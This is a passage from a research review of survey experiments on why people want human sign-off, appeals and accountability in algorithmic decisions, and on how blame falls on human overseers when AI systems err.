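The bound of 5 points is a judgement, and it is stricter for some features than for others. A bias audit was worth 6.6 points in the most accurate systems, and the data are consistent with a rise of 3.2 points, which would increase its value by almost half. The audit's pass therefore means rather little. For appeals, which were worth 15.0 points, the upper end of the interval is a rise of 2.2 points, so they would also have passed with a bound of 3 points. By the same arithmetic as before, we would expect a rise of 2.2 points if people thought appeals would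 reverse about one wrongful rejection in thirteen. Either respondents thought appeals would correct very few errors, or they mostly wanted them for something else.

### Why the human failed the test

A human decision was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20 percent and 23.9 points at 30 percent. The interval for the change extends below −5, so Wang and colleagues couldn't call the change negligible.

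The error-correction account predicts that people will value a human more when the system is wrong more often, because there are more mistakes to catch. But the whole interval lies below zero, so the change that the data cannot rule out is a fall in the human's value. The failed equivalence test therefore doesn't support the account.

The fall may be a product of the scale, because gaps measured in percentage points tend to shrink when both options are unpopular. The published averages imply that, at a 10 percent error rate, systems with a human won roughly 74 percent of their comparisons and systems without one won 45 percent. At a 30 percent error rate, the figures were roughly 44 and 20 percent. The gap in points is smaller at the higher error rate, but adding a human multiplied the odds of winning by similar amounts, about 3.4 at 10 percent and 3.1 at 30 percent. When Wang and colleagues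 repeated the analysis using odds, the decline was no longer significant. They conclude that the human's value did not rise or clearly fall.

Another comparison supports the same conclusion. A human reviewer can rescue wrongly rejected applicants when the AI only makes suggestions, but not when the AI screens applicants first, because the reviewer never sees the people it screened out. Someone worried about wrongful rejections should therefore prefer an AI that only makes suggestions, and prefer it more strongly as wrongful rejections become more common. Respondents preferred it by only 3 points, and that margin stayed the same whatever the error rate.

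People valued an appeal slightly more when a human had already been involved in the decision, although this difference also disappeared when Wang and colleagues measured it in odds. If people saw human decisions and appeals as two chances to catch the same mistakes, we would expect them to value an appeal less after a human decision.

The test of human involvement has a weakness that the test of appeals mostly avoids. As in the permit experiment, respondents could take the stated error rate to describe the whole process, including the human. Someone who read it that way and cared only about errors would have no reason to value the human at all, let alone more at 30 percent than at 10. If respondents did read it that way, the flat line is less informative, but the 27 points are harder to explain. These respondents must have either disbelieved the stated rate or wanted the human for some reason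 other than reducing errors.

Job seekers may not have believed the error rates they were given. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, used vignettes about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and found a strong preference for procedures with a lot of human involvement. They explain this preference by suggesting that people think such procedures are more accurate. Job seekers with the same belief might have assumed that any system with a human in it was more accurate than stated. But if they expected a human to fix a constant share of the errors, they should still have valued the human more when there were more errors. For that value to stay the same at every error rate, they would have to expect the human to correct the decisions for a fixed number of applicants, perhaps those with unusual careers, however bad the system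 was with everyone else.

### What else could explain a flat line

These results fit a wish for accountability, which predicts little change as errors rise. But an applicant can't learn from any of the six features who answers for a wrongful rejection. The closest feature is the appeal, which has a human review the case but doesn't require anyone to justify the first decision or face consequences for it.

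Other wishes fit just as well, including the wish for a chance to put one's case, which psychologists have studied for half a century. Researchers on procedural justice, the fairness of how a decision is made, call this chance "voice". John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued early on that people value procedures for the control they give over the outcome. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also value procedures for what they signal about their standing and whether others respect them. According to Wang and colleagues, Robert Folger found in 1977 that people with a voice felt less unjustly treated even when it did not improve their outcome, and Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found in 1990 that having a voice made a decision seem fairer even when people were heard too late to change it.

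People who speak too late to change a decision cannot correct an error, so the second finding is good evidence that people value being heard for its own sake. It doesn't show that they want someone to be accountable to them. A manager who listens politely to a rejected applicant can satisfy the wish to be heard without answering for the decision.

No job seeker in this experiment learned their own outcome. Wang and colleagues varied how often the system fails, and a respondent who expected to be among the successful applicants could be fairly calm about a 30 percent error rate. The experiment therefore did not directly test Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld's 1996 conclusion that fair procedures matter most to people who get bad outcomes, which might have led one to expect a rise.

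*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In its online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. This would explain the flat line for appeals. An unqualified applicant whom the system correctly rejected wants the job, rather than oversight or accountability. She gains from a second chance with a sympathetic human regardless of how many qualified people the system turns away.

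A concern for dignity may also explain why people want human sign-off. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three experiments on loans, insurance and similar decisions, and found that participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. An applicant who objects to being judged by what is generally true of people like her will object even when the system is accurate.

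Finally, respondents may have wanted errors corrected but doubted that appeals would correct them. The screen showed only that a re-review was available, not how often one succeeded. People have little reason to trust re-reviews by an employer whose system wrongly rejects 30 percent of good candidates. If trust in appeals falls as the need for them grows, the two effects could cancel out. Wang and colleagues accept that their design can't rule this out. It is the best remaining defence of the error-correction account, though it requires the effects to cancel almost exactly.

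Some people do ask for accountability when they can say what they want. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that people subject to algorithmic decisions asked for help in understanding and contesting them, and also for "appropriate responsibility attribution". We can't tell from the hiring experiment how much of the 27 points this wish accounts for.

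The experiment also provides little evidence about human sign-off in the narrow sense, because the human makes the decision in both versions that include one. No version offered job seekers an equivalent of the second bank clerk, who approves whatever the machine recommends, so the results can't show how much of the human's value would remain if the human only signed.

### A supervisor who made no difference

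A loan experiment comes closer to that case. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had refused. Some read that the process was fully automated, and others that a bank employee oversaw the decision whenever the algorithm's confidence was low. Some were also told that Kim could contest the refusal, and others that she couldn't.

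The employee made no difference to how fair people thought the procedure was. Yurrita and colleagues again tested for the absence of an effect with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about seven times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the hypothesis of an effect. The chance to contest the refusal did have a strong effect on perceived fairness.

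This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly want errors caught, since sending doubtful files to an expert is a sensible way to catch them. But an employee who sees only the doubtful files may never have seen Kim's, and readers who noticed this had no reason to think a human had looked at her file. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruotong Wang and others in which a human supervised every decision and there was still no detectable gain in fairness.

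The format probably matters too. Each reader saw one version of Kim's story, while the job seekers saw two systems side by side and had to pick one, which draws attention to their differences. When Yurrita and colleagues asked Kim's readers what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 still wanted more human involvement, whether or not their version already had the employee. Some wanted a human for borderline cases, and others wanted Kim to be able to talk to someone.

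In one version of the appeals process, Kim could object to a refusal and supply new information, and the same system would reassess her. In the other, a different human would make a fresh decision from the original file. Both raised perceived fairness, with no significant difference between them. This suggests that much of an appeal's value lies in having a further step to take, whoever makes the final decision. Wang and colleagues cite a similar 2022 finding by Henrietta Lyons and others that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

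### Explanations and waiting times

There is some evidence that accuracy changes how much people care about procedure. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 261 Americans how important it was that an AI system could be explained in non-technical terms. The settings included hiring, vaccines and insurance claims, and the system's accuracy ranged from 60 to 90 percent. People rated explanations as less important when the system was more accurate, as we would expect if they want explanations in order to spot mistakes.

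But the decline was slight, and the average rating was at least 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 5 at every level of accuracy. The hiring experiment found much the same pattern, with an explanation worth 1 point more in the least accurate systems than in the most accurate. Error correction may well be one reason people want explanations, but it seems to be a small one.

Nussberger and colleagues also had people trade explanation against accuracy, using a slider that ran from a completely accurate system nobody could explain to a completely explainable one that was "not at all accurate". On average people favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high. Because the system at the explainable end was useless, this shows only that people won't give up all accuracy for an explanation.

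People will also give up human decisions if they get enough in return. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that American consumers preferred an algorithm to a human in a range of scenarios, and that cost, speed and accuracy strongly influenced their choices. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) found that most participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones. The job seekers in the hiring experiment never had to pay for a human decision or wait longer for one.

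In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people whether a public servant or a faster but less accurate AI program should decide welfare claims. Americans, who faced an eight-week wait for a public servant, would on average accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. Britons, who faced a four-week wait for a benefit called Universal Credit, would accept 5 points per week. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the Britons still leaned slightly towards the human, averaging 45.4 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the stated error rate can't explain that preference.

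In the welfare surveys, people who claim benefits were less willing to let the AI decide than people who don't, by about 6 points on the 100-point scale in both countries. Non-claimants who tried to guess claimants' answers overestimated their willingness. This is a reason to give weight to the job seekers' answers, since they were judging systems that might one day reject them. The welfare figures may be out of date, since the two surveys were run in February and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, according to *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), an earlier version of the paper.

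Dong and colleagues also told some of the British respondents that claimants could seek redress if they thought a refusal was unfair. These respondents believed it, but they were not significantly more willing to let the AI decide. This is surprising because people valued appeals highly in two other experiments. Perhaps Britons already assume they can appeal a benefits decision, or perhaps appeals only seem important when people compare a system that offers them with one that doesn't. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that people want a human decision-maker mainly to have someone to hold accountable, because a way to seek redress should then have made the AI more acceptable. But a redress procedure lets claimants complain without naming anyone who will bear the consequences if the complaint is justified.

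## Experiments that vary whether anyone answers for the outcome

The hiring experiment didn't vary who would answer for a wrongful rejection, but a few others did. The one about a drone strike compares accountability with errors most directly.

### A more accurate drone and an accountable officer

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, surveyed 999 American adults about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Respondents read that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. There seemed to be a training camp in a village, and the commander could choose between two drones. A human pilot would select the targets for one, and a computer program would do so for the other. Either could mistake civilians for insurgents.

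One group of respondents learned nothing more. The other groups also read how often each drone would make this mistake, according to data from earlier operations. One of these groups read in addition that officers in the chain of command were responsible for minimising the risk and would be "held accountable" for any unlawful killing of civilians. Everyone then said which drone they wanted the commander to use. The shares below follow from the published group sizes and odds ratios:

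| What respondents read | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of the risk | 7% |
| Both drones are equally risky | 14% |
| Both are equally risky, and officers will be held accountable | 16% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | 62% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | 67% |

A modest advantage in accuracy raised support for the autonomous drone by 48 percentage points. Having accountable officers raised it by 2 to 3 points, which could easily be chance. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a rise of 10 points, but even that would be only a fifth of the effect of accuracy. Rosendorf and colleagues repeated the comparison in a later survey with larger groups and again found no effect.

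Respondents' explanations also suggest they were concerned about errors. Most people in the first group who preferred the pilot said they were worried about accidents, and only 8 of the 216 people in the group mentioned responsibility. A separate sample of 300 Americans guessed that the chance of a mistake was about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one.

Someone who cared only about errors, however, would have had no reason to prefer either drone when the risks were equal, and 86 percent of the group given equal risks chose the pilot. Because the choice was forced, that figure doesn't show how strong the preference was. A modest difference in risk changed the answers of about half the sample, so many of them probably treated the human pilot as a tiebreaker. A third of respondents still chose the pilot when the piloted drone was much more dangerous to civilians.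 They either cared a lot about something other than errors or didn't believe the figures.

That something else could be dignity. A month later, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the same people how far they agreed with statements such as "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also asked whether a machine that carried out executions in prisons would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But this is only a correlation, and it was not significant among respondents who had read that the piloted drone was riskier.

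In the later survey, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone or the other, but 41 percent thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing. One respondent in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". People like this seem to object to the machine itself, even if they don't call it a matter of dignity.

The finding about errors also holds outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a further experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Mind over Metal* (2026). According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive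 of the weapons overall. The Center names risk and the type of enemy as the features that varied, so the result about accountable officers still comes only from American respondents.

### Why the promise may not have worked

The officers may have had little effect because people don't much care who answers for a mistaken strike, or because they care but didn't believe anyone would really answer for it.

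The later survey, of 1,037 Americans, supports the second explanation. Fifty-seven percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, and 55 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone morally responsible. Respondents who had just read about the accountable officers answered much like those who hadn't. The promise of accountability therefore failed to change these beliefs, and the experiment can't show what a more convincing promise would have done.

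People might not have found the promise convincing for several reasons. The officers would answer only for unlawful killings. If everyone follows the rules and the program still mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the killing may break no law. Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps worry about this kind of case, which the promise doesn't cover. Respondents also didn't learn who would question the officers or what penalty they might face, so the forum, one part of Bovens's definition of accountability, was missing.

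The promise also applied to both drones, so a respondent who believed it had a reason to think better of the piloted drone too, and no clear reason to switch. A better test would promise accountability only for the autonomous drone. For example, respondents could read that a named commander would have to face a public inquiry after any civilian death it caused, even if nobody had broken a rule.

Some of the evidence against the accountability explanation doesn't depend on the promise, though. In the later survey, people who thought autonomous drones made accountability harder were just as likely to choose them as people who saw no difference. Beliefs about accuracy, military effectiveness and the ethics of killing by computer did predict what people chose. So Americans choosing a weapon for use abroad can recognise an accountability problem without being put off by it.

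Accountability came up far more often in an opinion poll than in the drone experiment. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reports a 2020 Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries. Among those who opposed the weapons, 66 percent said that the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53 percent that they would be "unaccountable", and 42 percent that they might suffer technical failures. In the drone experiment, people had to explain their choice in their own words, and fewer than 4 percent of the first group mentioned responsibility. Many people agree that accountability is a concern when a pollster suggests it, but that may not be why they oppose the weapons.

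### When a decision goes badly

The drone respondents made their choice before anyone had been hurt. Accountability seems to matter more when a decision has gone against somebody.

*Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) reports three survey experiments on AI in public decision-making, with 1,135 participants in China. They tested how accountability and effectiveness affect a decision's legitimacy, or roughly whether people accept it as proper. Accountability mattered most when the decision brought citizens a loss, and effectiveness mattered more when it brought them a gain.

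We would expect this result if people want someone to answer to them, because few people demand an explanation when they get a benefit they want. But we would also expect it if people want errors corrected, because a refusal may be a mistake, and an agency that has to answer for its refusals is more likely to review them.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, found a similar pattern for decisions by American companies. They ran nine surveys in which people read short descriptions of decisions, most of them made by a computer program. The program might reject a job applicant, refuse an insurance claim or choose songs for a playlist. Respondents used a slider, scored from −100 to 100, to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

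Some of the surveys described a safeguard. The simplest was a notice telling people that a computer program had made the decision. This is how the other safeguards compared with that notice, in points on the scale:

| Safeguard | Respondents don't know the outcome | Respondents know the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 |
| Yearly independent audit for bias | −3.0 | +3.0 |
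| A professional hired to oversee the decision | −6.5 | −0.4 |
| Impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Surprisingly, when respondents didn't know the outcome, they thought a decision slightly less legitimate if a professional oversaw it than if the company only admitted that a program had made it. When they did know the outcome, the overseer made no detectable difference. In the loan experiment, too, supervision by a bank employee didn't make decisions seem fairer. In both cases, people gave little credit for a human they knew almost nothing about. Respondents here didn't know whether the professional could overturn a decision, and they may have doubted that someone the company paid would want to.

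Appeals mattered mainly when the outcome was bad. The average score for decisions with bad outcomes was −4.1 without a safeguard and 17.9 with an appeal, compared with 33.2 and 35.8 for good outcomes. The scores with and without an appeal seem to come from different surveys, so the size of the gap is less certain than the pattern. An appeal did little for decisions based partly on a person's race, so people apparently don't regard a chance to complain as a substitute for acceptable reasons.

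The audit and the overseer are more informative than the appeal because both are meant to catch errors but give the rejected applicant nobody to question. Respondents viewed them much less favorably than the appeal. This counts against the view that people mainly want errors caught, unless respondents expected audits and overseers to catch very few.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested the opposite case, in which safeguards are missing. British respondents read about AI in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. When the AI made services more efficient, people trusted government more but felt they had less control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply when the description stressed that the AI's decisions were hard to understand, that government couldn't easily stop relying on it, or that people had no way to challenge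 it.

This might help explain why a promise of accountability did so little in the drone experiment. If people already assume that somebody answers for what a government does, they learn nothing new from a promise of accountability, but would be shocked to learn that nobody does. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because most of the drone respondents already expected accountability to be harder with an autonomous weapon. The British result also supports it only loosely, because alarming descriptions of almost any kind tend to lower trust.

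### Who should answer, and to whom

Even if people want accountability, they may not want it from the person who signs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked 978 people in China to imagine they were about to receive a welfare payment. An AI system would calculate the amount, and staff at the Social Security Bureau would confirm it. The researchers varied who had to answer for the system (the AI itself, the company's developers or the officials operating it) and whether they answered to political leaders, experts or citizens.

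People preferred the officials to the developers by 0.30 points on a seven-point trust scale, and humans to the AI by 0.10 points. They also trusted the arrangement more when citizens asked the questions than when political leaders did (by 0.12 points) or experts did (by 0.18). Wang, Zhang and colleagues had expected experts to do better than citizens, and suspect that respondents saw Chinese experts as too close to the government.

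All of these differences are tiny. The largest, between officials and developers, is about 0.15 standard deviations, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. Nothing went wrong in the story, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues think a visible failure would have produced stronger reactions. That is plausible, because accountability mattered most for losses in the other Chinese experiments.

In every version, a staff member confirmed the payment and someone was accountable, so the experiment can't show how much people value having an accountable person at all. It does suggest that, if someone must be accountable, people slightly prefer an official close to the decision over the programmers. That may be unfair to the official. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that officials who can't understand or control a system may become scapegoats for its failures, much like the bank clerk with forty seconds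 for each file.

They recruited 1,672 people and excluded 578 for failing an attention check that asked who had to answer to whom in the story they had just read. If about a third of readers missed this in a story largely about accountability, quite a few respondents in the drone experiment may have missed it in a story about insurgents and missiles. Rosendorf and colleagues checked only whether people remembered the risk figures.

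### A human who can't afford to disagree

People may also want a human for a reason that has little to do with errors or accountability. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz tested this with real money in a university laboratory (*People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, 2022).

Students worked in pairs, earning money by moving sliders to the middle of a screen. The computer then doubled the earnings of one worker in each pair at random, so the pair had a joint sum to divide and could disagree about what was fair. Other participants, called deciders, had each proposed a rule for dividing the money, such as equal shares or payment by merit. The computer had drawn one of these proposals, and the workers didn't know which. Before starting, the workers could pay ten cents to choose whether a human or an algorithm would apply the rule to their pair, or they could express no preference.

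The algorithm always applied the rule exactly. In the first study, the human decider could switch to a different rule at no cost. In the second, a decider who switched would lose their entire ten-euro fee.

| Human decider on offer | Chose the human | Chose the algorithm | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to switch rules (60 workers) | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| Loses the fee by switching (58 workers) | 14% | 19% | 67% |

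The second decider is much like the second bank clerk. Only 8 of the 58 workers would pay ten cents for a human like that, and 11 would pay the same for the algorithm. Most of the workers saw no point in nominal review. The samples are small, but the evidence is unusually direct, since it comes from people whose own earnings depended on the decision.

Jauernig and colleagues conclude that people value a human's freedom to depart from a rule rather than a human as such. They also argue that the workers weren't looking for someone to blame, since they could have blamed the second decider as well as the first.

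But blame normally depends on whether the person had a choice. A decider who would have lost ten euros by switching has a good excuse for an unfair split that a decider free to switch would lack. So people who wanted someone to blame would also have lost interest in the decider who stood to lose money. And the workers couldn't question or penalise either decider, so neither was accountable in Bovens's sense. The experiment is good evidence against the cruder view that people will feel better about a decision as long as some human is attached to it.

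The freedom that workers paid for made little difference. Only 4 of the 20 deciders who could switch freely did so, and all 4 went back to the rule they had first proposed. None of them seems to have switched because of a particular worker's bad luck. Workers who ended up with a free human decider had positioned about 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 for those who ended up with the algorithm. Jauernig and colleagues think weaker performers may have been hoping for mercy, though some workers may have tried less hard because they expected a human to divide the money.

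The workers wanted someone who could make an exception. Oversight also requires a human who can change the result, but here the algorithm applied the rule perfectly, so there was no error for a human to catch.

### Before and after the harm

The drone experiment suggests that people want fewer errors, while the Chinese experiments on gains and losses suggest that they want accountability. Both findings could be right, because the experiments put people in very different positions.

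One difference between these studies is that only some respondents had anything to lose. The Americans choosing a drone were in no danger from it, and nobody surveyed the villagers, who would have the strongest claim to an explanation. The Chinese welfare recipients were imagining their own payment, and the students in the laboratory were working for their own money. People who might suffer from a decision have more reason to care about who will answer to them.

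But a personal stake can't be the whole explanation. Martin and Waldman's respondents read about other people's job applications and insurance claims, and they still thought appeals made bad outcomes more legitimate.

Timing may explain more. The drone respondents could still protect the villagers by choosing the more accurate weapon, so it made sense to concentrate on accuracy. Once a missile has killed someone, nobody can correct the error, and people can only find out what happened and who should answer for it. Timing might also help explain why the value of an appeal didn't rise with the error rate in the hiring experiment, where nobody learned their own outcome.

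This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in country, subject and what they measured. To test it, researchers could describe the same drone strike to all participants, tell half that it had killed civilians, and vary whether a named commander had to face an inquiry. If timing matters, the inquiry should make a much bigger difference to participants who know about the deaths.

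It would also mean that surveys taken before anything has gone wrong understate how much people will want accountability later. A government might adopt autonomous drones because most citizens say they would accept a more accurate weapon, then find after the first mistaken strike that many of the same people want to know who will answer for it.

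## Experiments on who is blamed when a human could have stepped in

Human sign-off affects the person who signs as well as the people waiting for the decision. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses a loan, the clerk who approved the refusal may be blamed, even though nobody would have blamed the clerk if the system had acted alone. Researchers have tested this mostly with stories about cars, weapons and loans, in which a machine does harm and a human could, in theory, have stepped in.

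### A manual mode that nobody used

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for a machine's mistake if the machine had a manual mode, even when the human had no time or ability to use it.

In one of the experiments described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about someone who owns a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than a human driver, but one day it swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half read that the car could only drive itself, and the other half read that it also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how responsible the owner was, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and how angry they felt.

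People condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions, but the manual mode reduced the manufacturer's share. Arnestad and colleagues found the same pattern for a surgical robot that killed a patient, an AI system that missed a tumour on an X-ray, and a stock-picking program that lost a widow's savings.

One could defend some of this blame, since an owner who leaves the manual mode off has made a choice that an owner without one never had. But the story describes the car as a better driver than a human, so the choice was sensible.

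To find out why the manual mode mattered, Arnestad and colleagues told 454 Americans about an autonomous car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, people were more likely to think that the human had caused the accident and to imagine how the human could have prevented it. Both thoughts were associated with more blame. People blamed the human even when they had read that the AI made fewer mistakes than human drivers. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that people pictured the human doing better at that particular moment, despite the statistics. This explanation is plausible, but the ratings can't show whether these thoughts led to the blame or followed from it. Someone who is already angry with the human may decide for that reason that the human caused the crash.

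Nobody in these stories signed anything. But a clerk who approves a refusal is more involved in that decision than an owner who leaves a car in its usual mode is in what the car does, so people would probably blame the clerk at least as much.

### Sharing control with a machine

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about cars with two drivers, each of which could be a human or a machine. The first driver steers, and the second watches and can take over. In the main story, the first driver heads for a pedestrian, the second doesn't step in, and the pedestrian dies.

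Both drivers have made a mistake, but people blamed the human more than the machine, by very different amounts in the five studies:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 786 | 16.9 |
| Online workers, second study | 382 | 17.5 |
| Drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Story written like a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
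| Newspaper-style story, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The first three figures combine ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death. The last study is the best guide to what Americans in general think, and the difference there was tiny.

The human's presence also reduced how much people blamed the machine. In the second study, a fully automated car that killed a pedestrian received a blame score of 75.6. The score fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching, although the machine had done the same thing. Awad and colleagues made this comparison only with online workers, so the drop may also be smaller among the general public.

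Machines don't get this leniency when they drive alone. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. When a human and a machine act independently of each other, people seem to treat them alike. In three studies with 628 participants, reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found that whichever of the two broke the rules got more blame.

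Blame also depends heavily on who made the mistake. Awad and colleagues described another case in which the first driver was on a safe course until the second took over and swerved into the pedestrian. People put most of the blame on the driver who swerved, whether human or machine. A human who shares control with a machine is most exposed to blame when the machine errs and the human does nothing, because doing nothing looks like a second mistake. A clerk who approves a machine's wrongful refusal is in the same position.

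*Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) describes research finding that drivers of these cars get most of the blame, even for crashes that the researchers say drivers can't reasonably avoid.

Military operators don't seem to be blamed less when their weapons are more autonomous. *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), an earlier experiment by Rosendorf's team, described a strike that killed civilians and varied how autonomous the weapon was. Americans approved less of strikes with more autonomous weapons and thought them less ethical, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much. That may be fair to a commander who chose the weapon, but it is harder to justify for an operator, who presumably had less control over a more autonomous one.

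### Loan officers and mock jurors

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested a case much like the bank clerk's. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about an employee who processed loans in a team with either another employee or an AI system. An audit later found that the team had done something wrong, and participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members. In some versions, participants imagined being on the team themselves.

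| Who the human was, and what the team did | Human's share beside a colleague | Human's share beside an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, discriminated against applicants (first experiment) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Another person, falsified clients' finances | 51.4 | About 65 |
| Another person, misfiled applications | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Participant, lent too much | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Participant, discriminated against applicants (fourth experiment) | 45.3 | 55.6 |
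| Another person, discriminated against applicants | 55.1 | 64.1 |

People gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI, even when they were that human themselves. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI system as less free to choose than a colleague. In their second experiment, having an AI partner raised the human's share by 12.2 points, and this perception accounted for 5.3 of them. If they are right, people should blame a clerk less after learning that the clerk couldn't reverse anything, but the experiments didn't test this.

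The slider probably exaggerates the effect. Participants could take responsibility away from the AI only by giving it to the human, because the bank and the software company weren't on the scale. Making people divide blame can change the result. In research by the psychologist Minjoo Joo, covered in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people blamed a company less for a human-like AI's wrongdoing when they had to split the blame, but not when they rated each party separately.

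Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harm involving AI among the victim, the person using the system, the company that deployed it, and the system itself. Thirty-six percent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and cannot bear fault, and had to divide the fault again.

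One juror had assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. In reassigning the AI's share, the juror cut the company's to 30 percent and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45. The company would have had 55 percent if it had taken on the AI's whole share. In 73 percent of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes jurors who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. Without them, the victim or the user still took on extra fault in 26 of 95 cases. A company that deploys an AI system can't count on escaping blame, but jurors don't automatically hold it responsible for the system's mistakes.

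### How the overseer sees it

Outsiders may hold an overseer responsible even when the overseer doesn't feel responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a support system blocked some of the unsafe ones. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six, four, two or one. They could also reject every action, but rarely did.

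People with only one option felt less responsible afterwards than everyone else. Like the second bank clerk, they could do little except approve the system's choice. This arrangement was also the safest in the experiment. People made the best decisions under it because the support system always left the right action available.

Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Faas and colleagues had set up the last flight so that the drone would crash whatever anyone did, although some of the options looked reasonable. Participants with a choice still felt more responsible than those without one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which look like decisions but don't let the overseer prevent harm.

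The loan experiments suggested that working with an AI makes people feel more responsible. However, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people who worked on a task beside a virtual agent felt less responsible for the outcome. Both results could be right if any partner reduces a person's sense of responsibility, but an AI reduces it less than a colleague does.

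Someone who hands a decision over completely may escape some punishment. In the puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues, affected players gave an average bonus of 8.5 points after a wrong answer to people who had relied on their own work and 13.0 to people who had relied on the algorithm, a difference worth about 45 euro cents. Delegating to another participant brought no significant benefit. People who had delegated got an average of 8.3 points, and people who had used their own work got 7.3.

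This is weak evidence that a machine protects people better than a human delegate does. The 13.0 and the 8.3 come from separate groups of about 75 people, and individual answers varied so much that the gap could easily be chance. Participants didn't seem to exploit the effect either, since delegating to the algorithm (56 percent) wasn't significantly more common than delegating to a human (46 percent).

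If the effect is real, it fits the experiments on manual modes. The people who delegated couldn't take the task back, and the owner of a car that only drove itself couldn't take over either. A manager who hands loan decisions to an AI system may therefore escape some blame, while a clerk who has to approve each decision does not.

How harshly people judge an overseer also depends on who the overseer is compared with. Feier and colleagues cite research by Yochanan Bigman, Daniel Shank and others in which people blamed humans who monitored an AI less than humans who worked without one. A clerk who signs off on an AI's decision probably gets more blame than one who had no part in it, but less than one who made the decision alone.

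### Blame afterwards and wishes beforehand

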